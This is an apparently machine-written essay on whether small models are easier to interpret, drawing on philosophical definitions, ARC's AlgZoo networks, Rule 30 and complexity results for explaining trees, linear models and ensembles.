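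Some philosophers think interpretability is the wrong goal. Maya Krishnan doubts that the term has a clear meaning and that interpretability is an important problem in its own right. As Beisbart and Räz present her argument, people want interpretable models in order to do other things, such as justify decisions, find bias and combine a model's output with human judgement. These goals can be stated without mentioning interpretability, so Krishnan thinks people should pursue them directly. For example, a lender worried about discrimination could compare approval rates between groups without understanding the model.

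Beisbart and Räz reply that interpretability may have value in itself, and that it may be useful, like money, as a means to many different ends. The second reply seems better because a test for one kind of bias detects only that kind, whereas an overseer who understands a model may notice a fault that nobody thought to test for.

Räz answers the charge that interpretability is ill-defined by comparing it to mathematical proof. Mathematicians prove different propositions by different methods, but "proof" is still a meaningful term because people can check whether any given proof works. Similarly, one can say exactly what a reader grasps in a GAM or a small tree, even though the reader grasps each differently. This argument is convincing for a single family of models, although Räz concedes that methods for many other models don't yet exist. It helps less with comparisons between families, such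 as whether a small tree is more interpretable than a large network, because the answer depends on which sense of "interpretable" one chooses.

### Someone who has memorised GPT-2

*An Analogy for Interpretability* also argues that memorising every weight of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, would not amount to interpreting it. This holds under most of the definitions. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and needs roughly one multiplication for each of them to process a token. At one multiplication per second, without sleep, that would take a person about four years, so someone who had memorised the weights couldn't simulate the model. The model wouldn't be decomposable for them either, because memorising a weight doesn't reveal what it means. They would lack functional interpretability because they couldn't predict how the model would continue a sentence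 without doing the calculation. They would also lack mechanistic interpretability because, although they would know every connection, they wouldn't know which ones work together on a task.

Lillicrap and Kording made the same observation about real researchers. People who build image classifiers have a complete description of the network, because they have every weight and can inspect any part of it. Yet in 2019 nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt able to explain how such a network recognises a cat.

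The philosopher Paul Humphreys, quoted in Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), calls a system opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. Under this definition, whether GPT-2 is opaque to someone who has memorised its weights depends on which elements are relevant. It is not opaque to them if only the weights are relevant, but it is if the relevant elements include what groups of weights do together.

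Suppose the memoriser could also calculate as fast as a computer. They could then simulate GPT-2 and predict its response to any sentence, but still might not be able to describe its behaviour in general or say what any part of it was for. Simulatability is therefore not enough for the other kinds of understanding.

### One rule and two readers

Humphreys's definition mentions a person and a time, and Zednik stresses that a system can be opaque only to someone, not in itself. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) also defines interpretability relative to a user. It compares two routes from an input to an answer. In the first, the model computes an output and someone translates it into the user's terms. In the second, someone translates the input into the user's terms and the user predicts the output. If the routes always agree, the model is interpretable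 to that user, and if they agree only for some inputs, it is partly interpretable. Checking every input is usually impossible, since even 100 black-or-white pixels have about 10³⁰ combinations, so the definition is practical only if a few concepts the user knows carry all the relevant information.

A small example shows how much depends on the reader. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, imagine a student and a researcher who both look at a model that usually returns the XOR of its two inputs. The student can think only in linear terms, with each input pushing the output up or down by a fixed amount. But switching on the first input makes a 1 more likely if the second input is off and less likely if it is on, and no linear rule does both. The researcher can also think in terms of rules that bend, such as

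x₁ + x₂ − 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four possible inputs. The model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

The example unrealistically treats the student's ways of thinking as fixed. A real student could learn XOR in a minute or memorise its four cases. The reader still matters, but this supports including a time in the definition, as Humphreys did. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that linearity and sparsity are structures that suit particular users, not basic requirements of interpretability. They also hold that being able to predict a model's outputs is necessary but not sufficient, which fits the case of a student who only memorises the four cases.

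Gambhir and colleagues call interpretability subjective because users decide what they can interpret. Räz accepts that it depends on the audience but denies that it is purely subjective. On his account, people must be able to teach a grasp of a model, acquire it and check it in one another, so a feeling of understanding doesn't count. Whether the student and the researcher passed such a check wouldn't depend on whether they felt they understood the model.

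The two readers see the same model with the same parameters, so parameter count alone can't determine interpretability. The two properties could still be related for any one reader. The researcher, for example, might be able to read every small model and no large one.

### Where the definition already includes smallness

For simulatability, part of the answer follows from the definition alone:

1. To simulate a model, a person must do every calculation that it needs for a prediction.
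2. In any reasonable time, a person can do only a limited number of calculations.
3. Therefore no model that needs more calculations than that is simulatable.

The exact limit doesn't matter, since even a year would rule out the smallest GPT-2. If complexity means the number of steps and interpretability means simulatability, no model can be both complex and interpretable, so the two properties are not logically independent. The same argument applies if complexity means the number of nonzero parameters and the reader must go through the whole model, not just one prediction. However, a short description does not make a model simulatable, since a perfect chess program can be described briefly but needs far more steps than anyone could take.

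The other senses put no limit on size in their definitions:

| Sense | Requirement | Why size is not part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposability | Every part has an intuitive meaning | A linear model with 10,000 named inputs can pass, while one with three unnamed inputs fails |
| Algorithmic transparency | A person understands how training behaves | Proofs about training can cover models with any number of weights |
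| Post-hoc explanation | A separate method accounts for outputs | The same methods work on small and large models |
| Functional interpretability | A person grasps the outputs across all inputs | Anyone who knows that the 1,024-leaf tree computes parity can predict all its outputs |
| Mechanistic interpretability | A person knows how the parts produce the outputs | A chain of XORs for a million bits has 999,999 operations but only one repeated pattern |

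The same is true of computational interpretability, which is how little computing time it takes to answer predefined questions about why a model gave an output. Only proofs, experiments and work on trained networks can show whether smaller models are more interpretable in each of these senses.

Even then, researchers can still measure interpretability by a model's size. Billa and colleagues count nonzero coefficients or tree nodes because they consider tests with people too subjective and too hard to standardise. A study that uses this measure will always find smaller models more interpretable, regardless of how well people can use or understand them.

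Lillicrap and Kording claim that compactness has been necessary for meaningful understanding "at least so far". This could turn out to be false, and a recent result suggests otherwise. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero (2026) derives design constraints from a definition of interpretability for a given user and builds language models that satisfy them. These models perform as well as equivalent opaque ones, and Barbiero concludes that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how people design models.

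## Small models that resist understanding

Small models can be opaque for different reasons. In some, the parts don't stand for anything a person would recognise. In others, the parts work together so closely that nobody can explain one without the rest. A person can also understand every part of a tiny system and still be unable to predict what it will do after a million steps.

### Parts without meaning

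MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a grid of 784 grey pixels. A decision tree that makes three checks per image, each comparing one pixel with a threshold, names the right digit about half the time. It has at most seven checks in total and eight leaves, so it can't name all ten digits. A person could apply it by hand in seconds, which makes it simulatable. But this small tree isn't decomposable, because a check like "is the pixel in row 15, column 14 brighter than 120?" matches nothing that people notice about a digit, and the tree doesn't show why training picked that pixel.

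A reader can follow the tree if it instead uses five quantities that people can name: the image's average brightness, the brightness of its outline, its number of corners, its width and its height. The top of the tree labels anything narrower than 7.5 pixels a 1, and a check near the bottom uses the number of corners to separate 4s from 7s. With three levels, though, this tree gets only 33 percent of its training images right. It needs about ten levels, which allow up to 1,023 checks, to reach roughly 50 percent. So the tree with meaningful parts may need to be more than a hundred times as large to match the accuracy of the one without them.

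A model that uses pixels can be hard to understand only because its parameters are shown as a list. A linear classifier for MNIST has 784 weights for each digit, and nobody could make sense of them in a column. When they are laid out as a picture, with positive and negative weights in different colours, the weights for 0 form a ring around a blank centre, and those for 3 show its curves. This doesn't help with the tree, whose seven pixels form no picture, so the linear classifier is clearer than the tree even though it is larger.

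Linear models can be hard to interpret when they use the heavily engineered inputs that Lipton described. A lender's model might have three weights, one of which multiplies the logarithm of an applicant's average balance over 90 days divided by the spread of those balances. The weight is a single number, but a loan officer would have to explain the whole formula to tell the applicant what it means. Arguably, this model isn't really small, because its complexity has moved into the code that prepares the inputs. It has few parameters, but the description length of the whole system may be large. An overseer who hears that a model is "just a linear regression" may learn only that it has few parameters.

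Inputs with plain names can cause trouble too, as vaccination did in the model of flu risk. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) points out that correlations between inputs can also give a negative weight to one that ought to count positively. Take the formula

rent = 400 + 12 × area − 60 × rooms.

A linear model that predicts the cost of a flat from its area and number of rooms gives 700 for a one-room flat of 30 square metres and 1,180 for a three-room flat of 80. Flats with more rooms cost more, yet the weight on rooms is negative, because at a fixed area more rooms means smaller ones. A reader can work this out with two inputs, but it is much harder with thousands or millions. According to KDnuggets, linear models may then be no easier to interpret than deep networks. A linear model with a million inputs isn't small, however, so this is better evidence against the usual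 ranking of model types by interpretability than against the belief that small models are easy to understand.

### Do the labels do all the work?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, takes the point about names much further in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. He challenges the idea that models built from logic, probability or cause and effect, which people often draw as boxes joined by arrows, are easier to interpret than deep learning systems. A well-known example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl looks perfectly clear. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery.

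Wentworth replies that the mathematics doesn't use the labels. The same five boxes could show how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If the labels were random strings, the model would give exactly the same numbers, but a reader would have no idea what it was about. Wentworth holds that interpretability means connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world. On this view, somebody has to check that a box labelled "tree" really tracks trees, just as they would for a neuron that seems to respond to trees. A label can make people think they have already checked, and Wentworth suggests we may be lucky that deep learning, with its unlabelled neurons, is ahead.

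One commenter on the post agreed with its main point but thought the title too strong. The commenter argued that a probabilistic model with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than a deep network that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem, but that nobody can interpret either model if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. It seems correct that size matters in the first case, because five unlabelled parameters leave few possibilities to test.

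Others defended the labels because engineers can tie them to the world before the model runs. "Season" may come from a calendar, for example, and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. This works for a diagram that a person builds by hand. But Wentworth answered that such models could match deep learning only if software generated most of their structure from data, and then nobody would have chosen what the boxes in the middle mean.

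Another reply was that structure helps even without labels. A reader can trace any decision back through a tree. If researchers discovered that a neural network was performing a standard kind of probabilistic inference over a huge diagram, they would call it great progress, even though the diagram would still be unreadable. Someone who builds the diagram directly starts with that knowledge. Wentworth partly accepted this argument.

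In one exchange, Wentworth and a commenter disagreed about what "interpretable" means. The commenter imagined a handwritten tree detector that looks for green pixels. It works badly, but the commenter called it interpretable because one can predict that it will fail in an autumn wood. Wentworth called it uninterpretable because its "tree" output doesn't reliably track trees. A program can thus be interpretable in the commenter's sense, that we know how it works, without being interpretable in Wentworth's sense, that its parts mean what their names suggest.

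Wentworth's argument is strong against the idea that a tidy structure gives a model's parts their meaning, but it doesn't affect simulatability. A person can still work through five boxes with scrambled labels and see that the first affects the last only through the others. The person can't say what any of it represents, though, much like the loan officer whose inputs had become x₁, x₂ and x₃.

### Entangled parts

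Some small models are hard to understand because of their weights, even though the meaning of their inputs is clear. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks meant as test cases for fully understanding neural networks. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each was trained on a simple task. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into a model with 432 parameters but failed to understand it fully.

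These two models, and a smaller one with 10 parameters, find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Given 2, 5, 3, 7, the right answer is the second position, which holds the 5. They are recurrent networks, meaning that they take in one number at a time and update the same few neurons at every step:

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(A hₜ + b xₜ), for t = 0, 1, …, n − 1

scores = C hₙ

Here xₜ is the number that arrives at step t, and hₜ is the list of values of the d neurons. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The table A holds the weights between neurons, b holds one weight per neuron for the incoming number, and C turns the final values into a score for each of the n positions. The model's answer is the position with the highest score. The model therefore has d² + d + nd parameters.

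| Neurons | Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's understanding | Best handcrafted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | wrong about once in 13,000 | full | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less full | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | incomplete | 99%, with 22 neurons |

In ARC's view, explaining a trained model means giving a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. A mechanistic estimate deduces the model's accuracy from its weights, whereas the ordinary method runs the model on random examples and counts the correct answers. Some mechanistic estimates are nearly worthless. For a model that chooses among ten positions, for example, one could estimate 10 percent without looking at the weights.

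ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways. The more practical one compares their error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat. Running the 432-parameter model on 10,000 random lists measures its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. This takes about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method, given suitable advice about the model, can always do at least as well as sampling.

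The stricter grade comes from surprise accounting, which measures coincidences in bits. An event with an even chance counts as one bit, and one with a 1-in-1,024 chance counts as ten. The analyst adds up the surprise of everything they had to check in the weights for the explanation, plus any surprise about the model's accuracy that the explanation leaves. ARC considers a model fully understood if the total is no more than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. For example, if only one in 2⁴⁰ settings of the weights would do as well, training supplied about 40 bits. Roughly, an explanation with a much higher total treats things that have a common cause as separate coincidences.

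#### Ten parameters and 40 bits

With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller. ARC wrote down weights that always find it:

A = (−1, +1; +1, −1), b = (+1; −1), C = (+1, −1; −1, +1),

where a semicolon starts a new row. Suppose the list is 3, 5. After the 3, the neurons hold 3 and 0. After the 5, they hold 2 and 0, because the first is −3 + 5 and the second is 3 − 5, which ReLU turns into zero. The scores are 2 and −2, so the answer is the first position, as it should be. In general the first neuron ends up with the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and the second neuron with the amount by which the first exceeds the second. One of them is always zero.

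After ARC rescales the neurons, which changes no output, the trained model's weights have the same signs as these but different sizes. To explain the model's accuracy, ARC looked at the difference between its two scores. Because the model uses ReLU, the plane of all pairs (x₀, x₁) splits into six wedges, and within each wedge the difference is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive a₀ and a₁. In four wedges, the model answers correctly as long as the appropriate coefficient is larger. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes, so their coefficients must be almost equal, and in the trained model they agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

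From this ARC deduced an error rate of one in 2π × 2¹¹, or about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to do as well. The surprise adds up as follows:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 weights in A is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
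| That the coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹ in each of two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The calculation is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that selected the model, since bringing the last two pairs of coefficients together probably took some optimisation during training. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it seems safe enough for a model with ten weights.

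The method was close to brute force, since it went through the wedges one at a time. The number of such pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps, and for a much deeper model the checks would take up more bits than the weights. Even for a model with 32 parameters, ARC no longer considered a purely brute-force account adequate. It used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat many pieces together, and produced two estimates, one requiring less compute than the other, which roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this model, but is less sure.

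#### The 432-parameter model

With 16 neurons and ten numbers, ARC gave up on brute force and looked for neurons with recognisable jobs. It found some. Neurons 2 and 4 take almost no input from the other neurons, and together they keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of their two old values, and neuron 4 takes the amount, if any, by which the new number exceeds that sum. For the list 2, 5, 3, 7 they go through these values:

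| New number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The sum is the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Neurons 6, 7 and 1 build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the gap between the running maximum and the newest number. Neurons 6 and 1 hold similar gaps, but neuron 6 uses a maximum that leaves out the number just before the newest, and neuron 1 uses one that leaves out the number before that. These leave-one-out maxima are useful for the task. In the list above, leaving out the 7 lowers the maximum to 5, the second-largest number, while leaving out any other number doesn't change the maximum.

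ARC also built a 22-neuron model by hand that takes the idea further than the trained network does, computing all ten leave-one-out maxima and using them to find the answer. This model is right 99 percent of the time, compared with 95.3 percent for the trained one. With the same three tables of weights, it has 726 parameters, although many of them may be zero. The larger model is therefore both easier to understand and more accurate.

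The two models show that a higher parameter count can go with better mechanistic interpretability on the same task. The trained network may be opaque because it is too small. Its 16 neurons are not enough for the 22-neuron scheme, so training may have had to make neurons share jobs. But ARC didn't test this, and a trained network with 22 neurons might be just as tangled. The models also differ in how they were made. The handcrafted model's designers knew the plan before they wrote down a weight, while training to reduce errors does nothing to make the result readable. The handcrafted model may also be the simpler of the two by description length, since its weights follow a plan that can be stated briefly.

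ARC's account leaves much of the trained model unexplained. Most of the remaining 11 neurons are densely connected to the others, and ARC could not match most of the trained model's neurons to those of the handcrafted one. Its descriptions of the five neurons it did describe are approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated neurons. ARC says that matching sampling on this model would be a major research breakthrough, and it has posed this as a public challenge.

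Two readers analyzed the model in the comments under ARC's post. One found that a simple formula closely fits the values of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. The other disabled parts of the network and found that almost every change badly hurt its accuracy, which suggests that it uses all its neurons. But setting every number in a list except the two largest to zero raised its accuracy to 100 percent. This reader also found that the neurons' joint state moves along a spiral with each step, and that the angle along the spiral indicates the position of the answer. A smaller correction separates lists in which the largest number comes before the second-largest from those in which it comes after.

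Someone then asked the second reader to turn this into an estimate of the accuracy, deduced from the weights rather than from watching the network run. The reader next recorded which neurons are active at each step, which reduced the network to a linear formula for each of the 90 ways to place the two largest numbers in ten positions. In the lists where the second-largest number comes first, one direction accounts for 87 to 93 percent of the variation in the scores. Where the largest comes first, it takes three directions to account for 94 to 98 percent. This is progress, but neither reader produced the estimate that ARC wants.

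#### Is the standard too strict?

A mechanic can understand an engine without being able to calculate how often it will fail to start, so it may be unreasonable to demand an accuracy estimate from someone who claims to understand a network. An algorithm could also produce such estimates without helping anyone understand the model better. ARC ultimately wants an algorithm that produces the estimates, and concedes that "interpretability" is perhaps the wrong word for that goal.

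However, ARC's understanding of the 432-parameter model also falls short by easier standards. ARC generally regards matching sampling as easier than full understanding, but it couldn't match sampling for this model either. Someone with no interest in estimates would still want to know what most of the neurons do, and ARC could say approximately what five of the 16 do.

The model is interpretable in some senses. Working through one list takes fewer than 2,900 multiplications, which a person could do in under an hour at one per second, so the model is simulatable by the standard of a single prediction. It also has a good deal of functional interpretability, because anyone who knows the task can predict its answer about 95 percent of the time without looking inside. But it lacks mechanistic interpretability, because nobody has explained how most of its neurons combine to produce that answer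 or, as a result, why it gets the other 5 percent of lists wrong.

Whether a model is opaque depends on who is studying it and when, and an overseer can't use an analysis that nobody has completed yet. A patient team may well finish analysing this model, given how far two volunteers got, but the labour seems to grow much faster than the model. ARC's brute-force method worked at 10 parameters, needed help at 32 and was hopeless at 432.

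The objection does limit what AlgZoo can establish, since AlgZoo gives no reason to think that any small model is impossible to understand. That claim would need something closer to the proofs that even a pair of linear models can be computationally hard to explain. AlgZoo also doesn't show that small opaque models are common. ARC chose these networks because they are challenging, and it mentions earlier work that aimed at full understanding of networks trained to balance brackets or do modular (clock-style) arithmetic. The 432-parameter model is good evidence that simplicity and interpretability are logically independent, but weak evidence about how often a model has one without the other.

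### A known rule with unforeseeable results

Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. Nobody trained it, but like ARC's networks it applies the same small computation over and over. If black is 1 and white is 0, the rule is

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right),

where left, centre and right are the three cells above the new one. There are eight possible combinations of three cells, so eight bits specify the rule completely. Written in the usual order they are 00011110, which is 30 in binary. Starting from a single black cell, the first rows are

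1

111

11001

1101111

110010001

and so on, each row one cell wider on both sides. Reading down the middle gives 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram noticed in the 1980s that this middle column looks random. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about it. Does it ever start to repeat? Are black and white equally common in the long run? And is there a way to find the nth cell with less than about n steps of work? Among the first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black and 499,974,962 are white, and the column hasn't begun to repeat. That settles none of the questions, because a pattern could begin later.

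All three were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, an amateur project's page on the problem. There has been some progress on the first. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column settles permanently on one colour from any finite starting pattern of black cells. If the starting black cells all lie within w cells of the middle, the middle column can keep its first colour for at most w + 2 rows. The paper leaves open whether a column can settle into any longer repeating pattern, including alternation between black and white.

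The pattern does have some regularity, because the cells along lines parallel to its edges settle into repeating sequences. Nersissian (2026) proved in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* that the lengths of these repeats grow without limit as the lines get further from the edge. The 54th line from the right edge repeats only every 4,194,304 rows. The middle column crosses lines further and further from the edge as it goes down, and Nersissian says the theorems about these lines don't determine how the column behaves.

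Rule 90, a close relative of Rule 30, also takes eight bits, but its middle column is easy to predict, so the size of the rule isn't what makes Rule 30 hard. Rule 90 sets each new cell to left XOR right. From a single black cell, its pattern is symmetric about the middle, so the two neighbours of the middle cell always match, their XOR is 0, and the middle column stays white forever after the first row. Rule 30 is not symmetric, because its OR includes the centre and right cells but not the left, and nobody has found an equivalent argument for it in forty years of work.

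Someone who knows Rule 30 has complete mechanistic interpretability, since there is nothing more to learn about how each cell gets its colour. They could also work out any early row by hand. They lack functional interpretability for the middle column, because they have no shortcut for finding the colour of its trillionth cell and would need a very long calculation. The perfect chess program is similar, except that nobody could ever run it to the end, whereas a computer can easily run Rule 30 for a billion steps.

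A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to carry out every step. People often give Rule 30 as an example, but this is a conjecture. Wolfram's third question is, in effect, whether a shortcut exists, and nobody has proved that it doesn't. Shortcuts can go undiscovered for a long time. Until the 1990s people assumed that finding the nth digit of π meant computing all the earlier ones, but then Simon Plouffe found a way to avoid that, although the known methods still take at least about n steps.

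A shortcut through part of a small machine's computation may not be enough to understand it, either. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table, which has only 12 entries for a machine with six states and two symbols. According to the Russian news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge built a system on the AI model Gemini that found compact rules for 11 such machines, each rule covering many steps at once, and proved them correct. It is still unknown whether any of the 11 machines ever stops.

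*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that a very capable AI system interacting with a complicated environment will probably be irreducible, as ecosystems seem to be. Someone who knew its circuits in detail would then be unable to predict its behaviour more efficiently than by running it in that environment. According to the essay, coarser models can still make reliable predictions, but these would probably be limited in scope.

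A commenter replied that coarse predictions may be the ones that matter. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Likewise, we can be certain without running Rule 30 that its pattern will be 2,000,001 cells wide after a million steps. This reply seems right, and it means that irreducibility rules out only some kinds of functional interpretability. How much this limits an overseer depends on the question. One who wants to know whether a system will ever do one particular thing, as with the machines that may or may not stop, might be unable to find out even with a complete account of a very small mechanism.

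Most trained models are less extreme than Rule 30 because they run for a fixed number of steps, so anyone can get the output for a given input by running them. Models that feed their own outputs back in are closer to Rule 30. Language models do this when they write, and recommendation systems do it when their choices affect what people click on next. People have failed to predict the results of even simple rules for ranking a social media feed.

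## Which models are computationally hard to explain

ARC's verdict on its 432-parameter network depended on who had studied the network and for how long, and a more skilled team might overturn that verdict. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed a comparison that doesn't depend on anyone's skill. They chose several questions a person might ask about a model's output, and worked out how fast the computing time needed to answer each one grows with the model's size. If the time grows much faster for neural networks than for decision trees, trees are more computationally interpretable with respect to that question. The proofs largely support the usual ranking of model types, but give much less support to the idea that smaller models are easier to explain.

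### Questions about one refused applicant

Suppose an applicant has savings but no income or job. The loan rule requires 3 × income + 2 × savings + 1 × job ≥ 3. The applicant's total is 2, so the lender refuses the loan.

The *minimum change required* is the smallest number of facts that must change to reverse the decision. Here it is one, because a job would bring the total to 3. For an approved applicant who has all three things, it is two, because losing the income alone still leaves a total of 3.

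A *sufficient reason* is a set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. "No income and no job" is a sufficient reason for the refusal, since the total then can't exceed 2. "No income" alone isn't enough, because people with savings and a job get the loan without an income. "No job" alone isn't enough either, so the smallest sufficient reason contains two facts. Barceló and colleagues studied both finding the smallest sufficient reason and the easier task of checking whether a proposed set is sufficient.

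*Counting completions* means fixing some facts and counting how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval. If we fix only the savings, three of the four possible applicants get the loan. If we fix only the lack of income, one of the four does.

A *Shapley value* is one input's share of the credit or blame for a decision. Suppose each fact is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others. Before we know any facts about the applicant, the chance of approval is 5/8, or 15/24. We then reveal the facts one at a time and note how much each changes the chance. A fact's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. For this applicant, the values are −10/24 for the lack of income, −7/24 for the lack of a job and +2/24 for the savings. Together they lower the chance from 15/24 to zero.

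All these answers follow from the list of eight decisions, so they are the same whether the rule is written as a sum, a tree, three voting trees or a network. With 100 yes/no inputs, though, the list would have about 10³⁰ entries, and the time needed to find the answers would depend on the form of the model.

### What counts as hard

A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. If the power is two, a model twice as large takes about four times as long. Checking every possible applicant does not take polynomial time, because each yes/no input added to the model doubles the number of applicants to check.

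*NP* contains the yes/no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether changing at most five inputs can reverse a network's decision. If it can, the changed inputs are the evidence, and running the network once on them confirms it. The hardest questions in NP are called *NP-complete*, and a polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for all of them. In *coNP*, every "no" has such evidence. Checking a proposed sufficient reason is a coNP question, because one counterexample shows that the reason fails.

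The *second level of the polynomial hierarchy* includes questions about whether some choice works against every possible reply. An example is whether some set of five facts fixes the network's output whatever the other facts are. Even checking a correct guess of the five facts is a coNP question. Finally, *#P* contains problems of counting how many solutions exist, and researchers believe the hardest of these are harder still.

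Nobody has proved that these grades of difficulty are different. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, it was still an open problem in December 2026 whether all NP questions have polynomial-time methods. The hardness results below assume that some do not.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem that asks whether some setting of n on/off switches meets a list of conditions, each involving three switches. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with n. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method as roughly exp(n/√log n). This still grows faster than any polynomial, so the results below are unaffected.

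### Trees and linear models trade places

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, set results for Shapley values beside those of Barceló and colleagues for the other queries:

| Query | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Minimum change required | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
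| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | second level |
| Counting completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley value | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Networks are never easier to explain than trees or linear models, and in most rows they are harder. Whether a tree or a linear model is harder to explain depends on the task. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy for a linear model but hard for a tree, while counting completions and computing Shapley values are easy for a tree but hard for a linear model.

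In a linear model, a computer can rank the facts by how much each one supports the decision. To find the minimum change, it flips facts from the top of the ranking until the decision changes. To find the smallest sufficient reason, it keeps facts from the top of the ranking until they guarantee the decision. Ranking doesn't help with counting, which requires finding how many combinations of weights reach the threshold. For the loan rule, a computer can tally the combinations that give each total. One combination gives each of 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, and two give 3, so five applicants reach the threshold.

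Such a tally stays short if the weights are small whole numbers, because many combinations share a total. A hundred whole-number weights between 0 and 10 can produce at most 1,001 totals. If the weights have many digits, nearly every combination may have its own total, and the tally becomes as long as the list of applicants. Barceló and colleagues proved that counting is hard for linear models in general but easy when the weights are small whole numbers, and that a computer can quickly approximate the count for any linear model. Neither result holds for networks, a difference that the two #P entries in the row for counting don't show.

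Counting is easy for a tree because each leaf covers a separate block of inputs. In the loan tree, one approving leaf covers four applicants and the other covers one, for a total of five. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder, because the chosen facts must block every path to a leaf with the opposite decision. One fact may block several paths, and no known fast algorithm finds the fewest facts that block them all.

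A computer can easily find a reason that contains no unnecessary facts, though it may not be the shortest reason. It starts with all the facts and drops any that the others make unnecessary, so the result depends on the order in which it considers them. For an applicant with income, savings and a job, dropping the income first leaves "savings and a job". Neither of those facts can then be dropped, although "income" alone would have been a shorter reason.

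These grades of difficulty don't separate shallow networks from deep ones, since the queries are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore used a finer scale that treats the number of permitted changes as a separate, small quantity. Under a further standard assumption, and with limits on how many digits the weights have, they proved that the minimum change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. Here, networks that are simpler in the sense of having fewer layers are also more computationally interpretable. However, the proof applies only to a large difference in depth and to one query.

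### Tiny members, pairs and a few big trees

An ensemble can be small because it has few members or because its members are small. Bassan and colleagues found that these two kinds of smallness have very different effects on how computationally hard the ensemble is to explain.

| Query | Many members of constant size | Linear models needed for the same difficulty | A fixed number of trees of any size |
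|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | coNP-complete | 2 | polynomial |
| Minimum change required | NP-complete | 2 | polynomial |
| Smallest sufficient reason | second level | 5 | hard even for one tree |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | 1 | polynomial |
| Shapley value | #P-hard | 1 | polynomial |

An ensemble of decision trees can be hard to explain even when every tree is small and easy to read, because the difficulty comes from combining their votes. Suppose there are 100 conditions such as "switch A is on, or B is off, or C is on". A tree with three checks and four leaves can test one condition. An ensemble combines 100 such trees with 99 trees that always refuse. Approval takes 100 of the 199 votes, so the ensemble approves an input only if it meets every condition. If the ensemble refuses every input, no facts about the input are needed to guarantee a refusal. Checking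 whether this is the case amounts to checking whether the conditions are impossible to meet together, so a fast method for doing it would also solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of such conditions can all be met.

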